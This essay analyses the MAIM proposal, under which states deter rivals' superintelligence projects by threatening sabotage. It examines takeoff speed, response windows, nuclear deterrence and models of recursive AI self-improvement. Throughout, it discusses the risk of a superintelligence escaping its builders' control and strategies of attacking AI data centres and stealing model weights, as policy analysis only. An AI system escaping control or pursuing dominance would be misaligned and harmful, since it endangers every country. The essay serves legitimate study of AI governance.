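# Can threatened sabotage deter a race to superintelligence if progress is fast or hidden?

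## The proposal to deter superintelligence projects by threatening sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between great powers, in which any state that tries to dominate the others with artificial intelligence can expect them to sabotage the attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed MAIM in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the AI company Scale AI at the time. The paper also covers keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and building up a country's own economic and military strength, but critics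 have mostly argued about the deterrence chapter.

The three authors define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. They think the most likely route is an *intelligence recursion*, in which a population of AI systems designs its own successors through fully autonomous AI research. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, distinguishes this from research in which AI merely assists human scientists. *Takeoff* is the passage from AI that roughly matches human researchers to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days or weeks, and a slow one lasts years. Whether threats of sabotage can work depends a great deal on how long takeoff lasts and how much of it other countries can see.

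### The argument and its premises

The argument for MAIM comes apart into three premises and a conclusion:

1. A state that alone possesses superintelligence threatens the survival of every rival, whether it controls the system or loses control of it.
2. Rivals will see this, and will run serious risks to prevent it.
3. Rivals can spy on such a project and disable it.
4. So a state that expects sabotage will hold back.

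The argument for the opening premise is that a rival has reason to stop a superintelligence project whether or not the state building it would keep control, so the rival need not work out which will happen. If the state keeps control, it has, in effect, a huge staff of scientists and engineers better than anyone else's, and it can field new weapons faster than its rivals can counter them. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents even while their nuclear deterrents still worked. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could dominate everyone, including nuclear powers, perhaps because it could find every missile submarine or shoot down whatever its victims launched. If the state loses control, the system endangers every country, including the builder's own.

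The proposal's weak spot is its claim about nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a state could probably protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep a credible ability to retaliate, even if it trailed badly in AI. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes the point more specifically (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). A government can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and even exotic methods of disabling an arsenal would probably miss some of it, which might leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney add that a large gap in AI capability may never open, because progress could stay gradual and a state that falls behind could steal the leader's model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI system.

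Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, replied in a comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay that much of this is compatible with the proposal. Rivals care about the gap in capability between the two countries, he argued, and would have less reason to sabotage anything if everyone could be confident that the gap would stay small. But once AI research speeds up, a lead of a few months can become a very large gap in capability. This seems right, though it makes the premise depend on a particular kind of takeoff. The question was still open when Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, described an overwhelming first-mover advantage as an expectation that drives the race rather than as a fact.

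Surviving warheads offer no protection against the other danger, a superintelligence that nobody controls. But a government that thought it would probably lose control of its superintelligence would have an excellent reason to stop even without threats from abroad. The governments that need deterring are the ones that think they can keep control, and in their case the argument depends mostly on the fear of domination.

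Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivals will see the danger by asking American readers to imagine the positions reversed. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay that accompanied the paper, they suppose that Beijing has taken the lead and is on the verge of a recursion. They think Washington might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips where developers train and run AI, and they see no reason to expect Beijing or Moscow to be more relaxed. Wildeford and Delaney reply that states may not reason that far. Training an AI model is currently normal and legitimate, while firing missiles at a data centre is not, so a government would have to be very confident that superintelligence means domination before it treated the training as equally bad. IAPS gives about 70% credence to the first premise of its own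 reconstruction of the argument because it expects China's awareness to grow as the effects of AI become plainer, but it allows that the Chinese establishment may still find talk of decisive advantage too futuristic.

Hendrycks and Khoja are less worried, because spying on foreign AI developers and preparing attacks on their computers are normal work for intelligence agencies and military cyber commands, even when the stakes are low. This is a good argument that the means of sabotage will exist, but a weaker one that anyone will use them, since a political leader would have to believe in the danger strongly enough to risk a war over it.

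The premise about capability rests on how developers build AI now. The most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja also call security at most AI companies remarkably lax, and think that powerful states could delay the supply of the best chips by months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from the race.

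### Why a state would hold back

The remaining step in the argument is that a state will not attempt a project that its rivals can sabotage. The Center on Law and Security (2015) defines deterrence as influencing an adversary's calculation of costs and benefits so that he does not do what you do not want him to do. Deterrence *by punishment* raises the costs by threatening some further harm if he acts. Deterrence *by denial* reduces the expected benefits by making the act likely to fail. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares denial to securing a parked car with cameras and anti-theft devices, which do nothing to the thief afterwards but make him less likely to try.

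MAIM deters mostly by denial, meaning that a state that tries to build superintelligence is prevented from getting it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* accordingly suggests that the threat of intervention alone could be enough.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND objected that a state would lose its AI programme whether it gave in to the threat or defied it and was sabotaged, so it might as well defy the threat and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection in order to answer it.

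Threatened sabotage deters a state only if the expected loss from going ahead outweighs the expected gain. Let V be what the state gains over holding back if its project succeeds, L what it loses compared with holding back if rivals disable the project, and p the probability that they manage to do so. Going ahead looks better than holding back whenever (1 − p)V > pL, which is the same as p < V/(V + L). If Rehman and colleagues are right that a sabotaged state is no worse off than one that held back, L is zero, and only sabotage that is certain to work will deter. The prize under discussion is a strategic monopoly over the whole world. If it is worth nine times the loss, sabotage must succeed more than 90% of the time to deter, and if it is worth ninety-nine times the loss, more than 99% of the time.

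Hendrycks and Khoja have a partial answer. They would tie the threat to especially risky activities, above all an intelligence recursion, and leave ordinary AI development alone. A state that stays within the limits keeps its data centres and its AI industry, while a state that crosses them may lose both, so L is greater than zero. They also argue that the threat does some good even against a state determined to race, because that state must spend heavily on protecting its project, which reveals its intentions. Both points are sound, but they don't show that L is large enough. Their conclusion that no state would in practice pursue dominance whatever the consequences in the face of such a response is a belief about how governments behave, and the arithmetic above could favour either racing or restraint. A government that took the danger of losing control seriously would also put a lower value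 on V, which would make it easier to deter.

### The escalation ladder

If denial alone is doubtful, a rival can add punishment, and the proposal has room for it. Hendrycks and colleagues borrow from nuclear strategy the idea of an *escalation ladder*, an ordered series of responses, each more severe than the last. Theirs has five rungs:

1. espionage against the developer;
2. covert sabotage of the project;
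3. overt cyberattack on its data centres or their power supply;
4. physical attack on the same targets;
5. wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls any attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack". It says physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and it recommends that states improve their cyber capabilities so that none has to use missiles. The lower steps on its escalation ladder work only by denial, which means stopping or setting back the project. Steps near the top add punishment, because the target stands to lose more than the project.

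States are supposed to discuss the ladder in advance, so that each knows the others are ready to use it and nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and treat the early rungs as a way to communicate. If talks have failed, a state can use a small act of sabotage to signal to the other side that it has crossed a line. This is in some tension with the appeal of covert sabotage, which is that the victim may blame an ordinary technical failure and so miss the message.

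### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Under MAD, a state waits. If the enemy launches, it launches back, and because the enemy knows this in advance, nobody launches. Under MAIM, a state acts before the thing it fears exists. Hendrycks and Khoja are clear about the difference: MAD is built on retaliation and MAIM on preemption, and they liken the latter to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The paper's own model for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment. (The TIME essay muddies this a little when it warns that rival projects "will provoke retaliation".)

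Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make MAD work. The attack that triggers a response is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons will survive the attack and reach their targets. Nuclear weapons do not escape their owners' control by themselves, and everybody understands all of this. Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM lacks clear red lines, visibility, attribution and common understanding, and they are uncertain whether it meets the other three conditions.

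Some of these do not apply if the scheme is preemptive. A state that sabotages a project before it matures does not need forces that could survive an attack from that project. Nor does it need to establish who attacked whom, because nobody has attacked yet. Khoja made much the same complaint in his comment, saying that the critics had written as though MAIM meant the two sides' AIs attacking each other, when it means that both sides' projects are open to sabotage. But he accepted that limited visibility and doubt about whether an attack would work make MAIM less stable than MAD.

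A state considering sabotage must also consider how the victim might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China's leaders took that seriously, they might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war, and their threat of sabotage would lose credibility. Khoja calls such a promise of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and considers it a plausible, if destabilising, way for a state to escape MAIM.

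The nuclear precedent is also awkward for MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that an early pursuit of nuclear monopoly gave way to the standoff of MAD. The part of the nuclear age that most resembles MAIM is the late 1940s, before that standoff. The United States held a monopoly for about four years, until the Soviet Union built its own bomb, which Washington did not use force to prevent.

### Description and recommendation

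Readers of the paper may be unsure whether MAIM is a forecast or a policy. According to the abstract, it "already describes" the position of the AI powers, but according to the answers to frequently asked questions at the back, it is a dynamic that "may soon exist". In TIME, the authors expected it to become the default regime as nations recognized the possibility. They deny that they are calling for attacks on facilities, and compare themselves to the analysts who described MAD without wanting a nuclear war. Yet the CAIS Action Fund, the Center's advocacy arm, has urged policymakers to implement the strategy.

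Wildeford and Delaney complained about this ambiguity, and Khoja acknowledged in his comment that the paper could have been clearer. He separated a descriptive claim from a normative one. The descriptive claim is that AI projects that need vast, centralised computing are vulnerable to surveillance and crippling attack by other states, and that those states will have a motive to attack if they face a large gap in capability or a high risk that a rival will lose control. The normative claim is that states should *keep* their projects vulnerable, even as changes in technology make them easier to hide or protect.

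The precedent for the normative claim is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers agreed to limit their defences because a state that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike. Similarly, states would agree not to fortify their data centres and to let others see some of what happens inside. Khoja thought a state could enforce part of this alone, for instance by threatening to sabotage a large underground site, but that other parts would need the other side's consent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States could instead protect and conceal its projects in the hope of winning outright. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements.

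It is plausible that projects were vulnerable in 2025, but much less plausible that this vulnerability was deterring anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja report that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, which fear of sabotage should discourage. Perhaps no government has yet made the threat forcefully enough. In that case, states would still have to build MAIM, and it makes sense to ask what that would require.

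### Earlier versions, and what they share with this one

Some writers on AI governance were discussing threats against other countries' AI projects before 2025. They described a "rival AI deployment problem", in which a state has convincing evidence that a rival will soon be able to deploy advanced AI and must acquiesce, negotiate an agreement before that happens, or threaten coercion. They thought an agreement was probably the least bad choice, because coercion could easily escalate further than anyone intended.

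In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 article for TIME, the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international halt to large training runs, the tracking of every advanced chip sold, and a willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike if a country outside the agreement built one. He wanted nobody to frame the matter as a conflict between national interests. MAIM starts from that conflict and is meant to use it to produce restraint without a treaty.

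The two proposals still share some assumptions. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, identifies the key assumption behind the airstrike proposal as the existence of some level of AI progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent smarter-than-human systems. MAIM relies on this at several points. Rivals have to notice the dangerous step and recognise it as dangerous before the project succeeds. They then need time to decide what to do, and more time if they plan to escalate in steps and wait for a response after each one. The builder also has to believe that rivals will notice, because the threat won't deter a state that thinks it can finish in secret.

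Jason Ross Arnold raised the problem of secrecy in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, and warned of sudden jumps in capability that would catch states off guard. David Abecassis argued that recursive AI self-improvement might be over in days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say it would take months to years, which they consider plenty of time.

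## How speed enters the argument: time to respond and reason to respond

For MAIM to work, a rival needs both the time to respond and a reason to, and both depend on how long a recursion would take, which is disputed. Slower progress gives a rival more time, but it also means a country loses less by being behind. If progress is slow enough, nobody has much reason to risk a war over it, so MAIM could fail even when there is time to respond.

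### The time to respond

A *red line* is the development that a state says, or lets it be understood, will trigger sabotage. The *response window* runs from the crossing of the red line to the moment when sabotage can no longer prevent the feared outcome. Within it, a rival has to detect the crossing, judge what it means and decide what to do, and then carry out the attack. So sabotage can prevent the outcome only if

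time to detect + time to decide + time to act < response window.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival needs 8 weeks to detect a recursion, 4 to decide and 2 to act, or 14 weeks in all. A 26-week window would leave the rival 12 weeks to spare, but with a 3-week window its attack would come 11 weeks too late. Even if better spying made detection instant, the attack would still come 3 weeks too late, because deciding and acting take 6 weeks.

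Twelve spare weeks may not be enough for a rival that wants to escalate in steps. If the first attack fails and each further attempt takes another 6 weeks to decide on and carry out, the attempts come in weeks 14, 20 and 26, and the third is too late. But an attack that doesn't stop a project may still delay it and so lengthen the window. Delaney, writing in a personal capacity in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, counts sabotage as significant if it delays American AI development by at least six months. If an attack in week 14 caused a delay that long, the end of the window would move from week 26 to week 52. The rival may therefore have time for several more attacks after one that causes a long delay, though a 3-week window would be too short for even the first.

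The time for effective sabotage can also run out earlier than it seems. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that sabotage works only if the lagging country acts early, because a leader that is far enough ahead has already trained sufficiently capable systems. Destroying the data centre after that does not destroy what the leader has learned or copies of the model stored elsewhere.

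The window for a response may also open too late. MIRI objects that a country that waits for a rival to deploy systems capable of recursion is reacting as late as possible. Acceptable uses, such as AI that writes software by itself, might be very close to a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. A country planning sabotage can prepare its cyberattacks years ahead and could even decide in advance what would trigger them, so detection is the hardest part of the response to shorten.

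All of this affects p, the probability that rivals disable the project. To do so, they must attack in time and the attack must work. If they have a 95% chance of attacking in time, and the attack then has a 95% chance of working, p is about 90%. That is barely enough to deter a state that sees the gain from success as nine times the loss from failure.

### What a lead is worth

Suppose two countries progress at the same steady pace and one is six months behind. It is always missing six months' worth of progress. Now suppose the leader automates its research and goes ten times as fast, while the follower continues at the old pace until it reaches the same point half a year later. By then the leader has made five years' worth of progress at today's pace. Even if the follower now speeds up tenfold as well, it stays five years' worth of progress behind. In general,

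gap in capability = lead in calendar time × pace of progress,

where the pace is a multiple of today's and the gap comes out in years of progress at today's pace. This is a crude measure, since nobody knows how much military power a year of AI progress buys, but it shows why the calendar alone is a poor guide. Delaney makes the related point that there is no threshold which automatically gives supremacy to whoever crosses it a week earlier.

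The gap also takes time to widen. On the day the leader starts its recursion, the follower is only six months behind. In the example, the gap is a little under two years of progress when the follower detects the recursion in week 8, and nearly three years when it attacks in week 14. A government has to act on a forecast, because waiting for proof that the gap is dangerous would use up the time it needs for sabotage.

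### The case that progress will be gradual

If the pace doesn't change much, such a forecast isn't warranted. Wildeford and Delaney write that from 2022 to 2025 the United States kept its lead, capabilities advanced at a "digestible pace" and China was only about six months behind. Governments tolerate worse disadvantages than that in other military technologies.

Theft could make the gap smaller still. Khoja suggested in his comment on their essay that stealing a model's weights is arguably a maiming attack, because it reduces the gap between the two countries. If so, it is an attractive one, since the thief gains a model without having to destroy anything. One reason Delaney gives for doubting that China would attack is that it may trust its ability to follow quickly, by theft or its own research, and see no need for anything more drastic. However, China has fewer advanced chips, so it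 might not keep up even with the same models. A stolen model also goes out of date faster if the leader speeds up. A copy taken a month ago is a month behind at today's pace, but would be the equivalent of ten months behind if the leader were moving ten times as fast.

Mazarr, who works at RAND and was one of Rehman's co-authors, gives a fuller version of the gradualist case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", over a longer time than some advocates suggest and very unevenly across fields. He thinks biology, scientific discovery and strategic decisions are too complex for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Even where AI helps, the benefits may take years because people have to validate the discoveries and manufacture the goods. He also expects developers to need new kinds of models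 and more varied arrangements of chips, which would make progress even more uneven. If he is right, there is no single moment when either side could impose its will on the other, so an attack would not be worth the risk at any one point.

Mazarr's point about validation and manufacturing is the strongest of these because it holds even if AI research becomes very fast. A superintelligence might design an excellent missile interceptor in an afternoon, but a country that wants ten thousand of them must still build them. Software is the obvious exception because it needs no factory. Hendrycks and colleagues include among their possible superweapons a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a state's critical infrastructure, but they class it as a subnuclear weapon, which would leave the victim's nuclear deterrent in place.

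Mazarr's point about small steps is weaker because it also requires the steps to come slowly. Everyone would have time to adjust to a thousand small steps over ten years, but not over a month. That the steps will be slow is his judgment about where the technology is going, and he gives no measurements of its pace.

### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

Nuclear weapons considerably strengthen the gradualist case. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) describes two possibilities for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. AGI may leave nuclear deterrence intact, in which case the winner of the race will not rule the world, or it may undermine nuclear deterrence, in which case it is a grave threat to international security whoever wins. A nuclear-armed rival faces the kind of domination that would justify attacking another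 nuclear power only in the second case, though fear that the builder will lose control of AGI could also justify an attack.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made the case for the survival of nuclear deterrence in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. They said deterrence depends on a secure *second strike*, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. To eliminate that ability, an attacker would have to destroy all the victim's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or build missile defences that stop the surviving weapons.

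Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. AI might help find them by combining sonar with magnetic measurements and satellite images of faint surface wakes. But submarines are getting quieter and the oceans noisier, and a defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses a single boat has probably failed. Winter-Levy cited an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least twenty years.

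AI looks more useful against the trucks that move Russian and Chinese missiles around. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI that searches them could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to hit. But the defender has cheap countermeasures that don't require advanced AI, such as putting netting over roads, building decoys and driving the trucks faster. A country that is well behind in AI can therefore still protect its arsenal.

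Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, considers a cyberattack on command networks perhaps the most plausible route, because a bunker 700 metres underground is safe from a targeted strike but the networks connecting it to the missiles may not be. Yet an attacker cannot test its malware, or a disarming strike, on the real target beforehand. Lalwani asked what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. The president would have to believe it strongly enough to launch hundreds or thousands of warheads.

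Classical deterrence theorists say that an attacker gains little from being able to destroy 90% of an arsenal, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. Advocates of "damage limitation", which Winter-Levy described as long-standing American policy, think that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. They would expect even an imperfect ability to disarm an opponent to make threats against it more credible. If they are right, a rival might have something to fear from an AI lead well before its deterrent disappeared. But the historical record suggests that the rival could still resist a lot of pressure. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, and they have not been able to make it do much that it doesn't want to do.

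Winter-Levy accepted that the survival of these deterrents depends partly on speed. He argued that "windows of vulnerability" open if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. Something similar happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter and the American navy became rather good at tracking them, though never good enough for a disarming strike. A state would probably notice a rival filling the ocean with sensors, but it might not notice that the rival had become much better at interpreting data it already collected.

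Slow progress gives a lagging country an alternative to sabotage. If the country has time to plan an attack without rushing, it probably also has time to build decoys and protect its command networks, which is much safer than attacking.

### The case that a lead could still disarm a rival

Pimpale thinks that adaptation would eventually fail because of its cost. He compares what an attacker and a defender must each spend to cancel out the other's next weapon. The defender loses this contest if a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, but wins if the interceptor costs only $100,000. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold, but only for a country with good enough AI. That country could then afford constellations of radar and laser satellites to find submarines, underwater drones to follow them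 and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Its rival could build more silos, but each might cost more than the weapons needed to defeat it.

Pimpale's numbers don't quite support his conclusion. A tenfold saving would cut the price of the interceptor from $10 million to $1 million, the same as the missile, but his example of a winning game needs a hundredfold saving. At the two satellite-launch companies he examines, research and development takes 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales take another 21–22%. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold saving, AI would also have to make materials, components and production work much cheaper. Pimpale argues that component costs could fall a lot, since a device that satellites use to measure their orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain perhaps a few thousand dollars'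 worth of parts. A tenfold saving is therefore possible, but much less certain than a twofold or threefold one.

Pimpale shows that a lead in AI could threaten a nuclear power without any sudden leap, by making engineering cheaper over a decade. The resulting satellites and interceptors would be visible for years. But sabotage of the AI itself would have to come long before they appeared, when the lead was still modest and the danger was only a projection.

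### How a recursion changes the comparison

Hendrycks and Khoja do not deny that the United States and China are probably only months apart, but they argue that a country that began a recursion could leap ahead to superintelligence while its rivals stayed where they were. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that AI's help in making smarter AI could turn a temporary lead into "a durable advantage". They also quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on what would follow if AI could do a decade's research in a year, or in a month. Company leaders have an interest in making their products sound momentous, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue only that a government cannot base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

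Hendrycks and colleagues had already explained how this might happen. They imagine an AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, with 10,000 copies working day and night. That is the labour of a million researchers, but they assume a far smaller effect on overall progress. Even a tenfold speed-up, they say, would fit a decade of AI development into a year. They add that a recursion could bring technological dominance even if it never became explosive, and that the advantage might last for years or indefinitely.

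If this is right, it answers Wildeford and Delaney, because a rival six months behind has a motive to respond when that gap is about to become five years' worth of progress. It answers Mazarr only in part, since validating discoveries and building factories do not speed up at the same rate as research. But the acceleration that gives rivals a motive also shortens the time they have to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja must therefore assume the same speed of recursion when they argue that rivals have reason to act and when they argue that rivals have time to do so.

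### Is there a speed that satisfies both demands?

Delaney writes that if takeoff is too fast, China may be blindsided, and if it is too slow, the United States may never get a decisive advantage. He suggests that a takeoff over months to years probably gives China time to notice and respond. This is plausible, but whether such a middle range exists also depends on factors other than the length of the takeoff.

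Suppose that five years of progress at today's pace separate the red line from superintelligence. The rival is six months behind and needs 14 weeks to respond, as before. It would risk a war only to avoid falling at least three years' worth of progress behind. Suppose also that the pace of progress stays constant once the recursion begins. All these numbers are invented.

| Pace (today's = 1) | Response window | Is 14 weeks soon enough? | What a six-month lead becomes | Is it worth a war? |
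|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 weeks | Yes | 6 months | No |
| 5 | 52 weeks | Yes | 2.5 years | No |
| 10 | 26 weeks | Yes | 5 years | Yes |
| 20 | 13 weeks | No | 10 years | Yes |
| 87 | 3 weeks | No | Over 40 years | Yes |

Sabotage is possible and worthwhile when research moves at between 6 and about 18 times today's pace. Altman's first example, a decade's research in a year, is 10 times today's pace, which is within that range. His second, a decade's research in a month, is 120 times today's pace, which is above it and leaves the rival about two weeks to respond.

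More generally, let T be the lead in years, G the smallest gap that would justify sabotage, Y the years of progress between the red line and superintelligence, and R the time the rival needs to respond. The pace k must then satisfy

G/T < k < Y/R.

If G/T is larger than Y/R, no speed gives the rival both the time and a reason to respond. This can easily happen. A rival that keeps its lag down to two months by stealing models has no reason to respond until the pace reaches 18, when it has barely enough time. If its nuclear deterrent is secure enough that it would tolerate a gap of ten years' progress, the lower limit rises to 20 and the range of workable speeds disappears. The range widens if the rival can respond more quickly or draws the red line earlier.

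A recursion would probably start slowly and speed up. Delaney suggests that the early stages, while a developer is still scaling up its automated research, would be the easiest to detect and respond to. An accelerating recursion therefore gives the rival more warning than a constant one of the same total length. But most of the gap between the two sides would open near the end, so the rival would have the least reason to respond when it had the best opportunity.

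The calculation also differs between rivals. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think that such a country might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. A country several years behind faces a large gap however fast AI progresses. Yet in April 2025 MIRI asked why there were still no visible threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, meant to stop AI progress. A small gap could explain this for China, but Russia is too far behind for that explanation, so either its nuclear arsenal makes the gap tolerable or its leaders do not expect the gap to matter.

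### Leaders act on the speed they expect

No government will know the pace of a takeoff in advance, so each will act on the pace it expects. Mazarr is confident that progress will be gradual, but he allows that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality. In 2026 he saw little sign that either Washington or Beijing expected a sudden shift. According to most of the reports he had seen, Chinese experts regarded the competition as gradual and thought putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. He added that this could change if a single profound threshold appeared.

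Such calm would be dangerous for MAIM if it were mistaken. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than influential Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could see a recursion begin, find no reason to stop it, and change its mind when it had little time left to act.

States may also react to a threat that never materialises. Hendrycks and colleagues sketch a scenario in which an American project outpaces China and keeps control of a recursion, but never achieves superintelligence. Beijing condemns the attempt as a severe escalation even though global power shifts little. Pimpale expects governments to change their behaviour even before anyone builds the weapons he describes. If they think AI may undermine their deterrents, they would have reason to expand their arsenals, shorten the time they allow for decisions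 and target one another's AI and chip industries.

Threatened sabotage can deter only if the rival expects progress fast enough for the lead to matter and the builder expects it to be slow enough for the rival to respond in time. A builder convinced that it can finish in three weeks will not be deterred, even if the work would take two years. If both governments believe the same forecast, it has to fall between these two limits.

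## How fast the transition could be

Abecassis's essay for MIRI gives no figure for how long a recursion would take, although Hendrycks and Khoja attribute an estimate of days or weeks to him. He says only that others find it plausible that a recursion could run too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja also rely on others for their own answer of months to years, which is what they take most projections to show.

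So the disagreement rests on other people's projections. Many of these forecast when AI will be able to take over AI research, but the response window depends on how long the recursion would take after that. It could last a month or ten years, whether it starts next year or a decade from now.

### Why a recursion would speed up or fade

Better AI speeds up AI research by adding to the research workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large this workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a model uses about half a million on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. If AI as good as an expert researcher cost no more to run than today's systems, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The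 leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

This workforce would improve AI software, so the same computers could run more researchers, or cleverer ones. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists describe the balance between these two effects with a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, continues at the same rate if *r* is exactly 1, and slows if *r* is below 1.

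Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation. Let A be the quality of AI software. Once AI does all the research, the size of the workforce grows in proportion to A, and

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β),

where c is a constant, λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The returns r are λ/β. Each time A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and the harder problems divide it by 2^β.

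They set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages of estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from the history of three fields of AI research. With these values, each doubling of A makes progress about 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements alone currently take to halve the computing needed to train a model of a given ability.

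The table below compares this run with a steady one and a fading one, in which each doubling takes 25% longer than the last. The 25% figure is invented.

| Doublings of software quality | Accelerating run (months) | Steady run (months) | Fading run (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 17 |
| 6 | 15 | 27 | 51 |
| 9 | 17 | 40.5 | 116 |
| 13 | 18 | 58.5 | 309 |

After 17 months, the accelerating run has completed nine doublings and the fading run three. The two look much the same for the first few months, so an observer might need most of a year to tell which was under way. If the accelerating run continued this way, it would reach infinity in month 19, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues accept that the model breaks down well before then, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and chip speeds are limited.

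### How long the window would be

Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, when a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The example in the previous section assumed that five years of progress at today's pace separated the red line from superintelligence. At 4.5 months a doubling, that is a little over 13 doublings, which the accelerating run completes in about 18 months. The rival in the example needed only 14 weeks to respond, so Hendrycks and Khoja seem to be right that a rival would have plenty of time.

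But progress is much faster at the end. The first 17 months bring about 3.4 years' worth of progress, and the last five weeks or so bring the other 1.6 years' worth. A rival that became alarmed only when progress was ten times as fast as today would be too late. Abecassis worries about this situation, which can arise even in a recursion that lasts a year and a half.

That rival, which is six months behind and would risk a war only over a gap of three years' worth of progress, would also have a motive to attack too late. In the accelerating run, the gap reaches three years in month 18, about a week before superintelligence. The rival's response takes 14 weeks, so to attack in time it would have to start in month 15, when the gap was about 16 months' worth of progress, less than half the gap over which it would risk a war.

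This run depends on the value of r, which is uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. In two of the three fields, the data are therefore compatible with a recursion that fades. The estimates also come from years in which developers kept using more computing. Some of the progress attributed to research effort may have come from the extra chips, in which case r would be lower in a recursion limited to the chips it started with. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including these might raise r.

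The value of λ, 1.40, is also surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their combined output. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that the model normally assumes a λ of at most 1, because some researchers would be expected to duplicate one another's work. If λ is set to 1 and β is lowered to keep r the same, progress takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17. This slows the recursion, but not enough to give a rival that notices it late time to respond.

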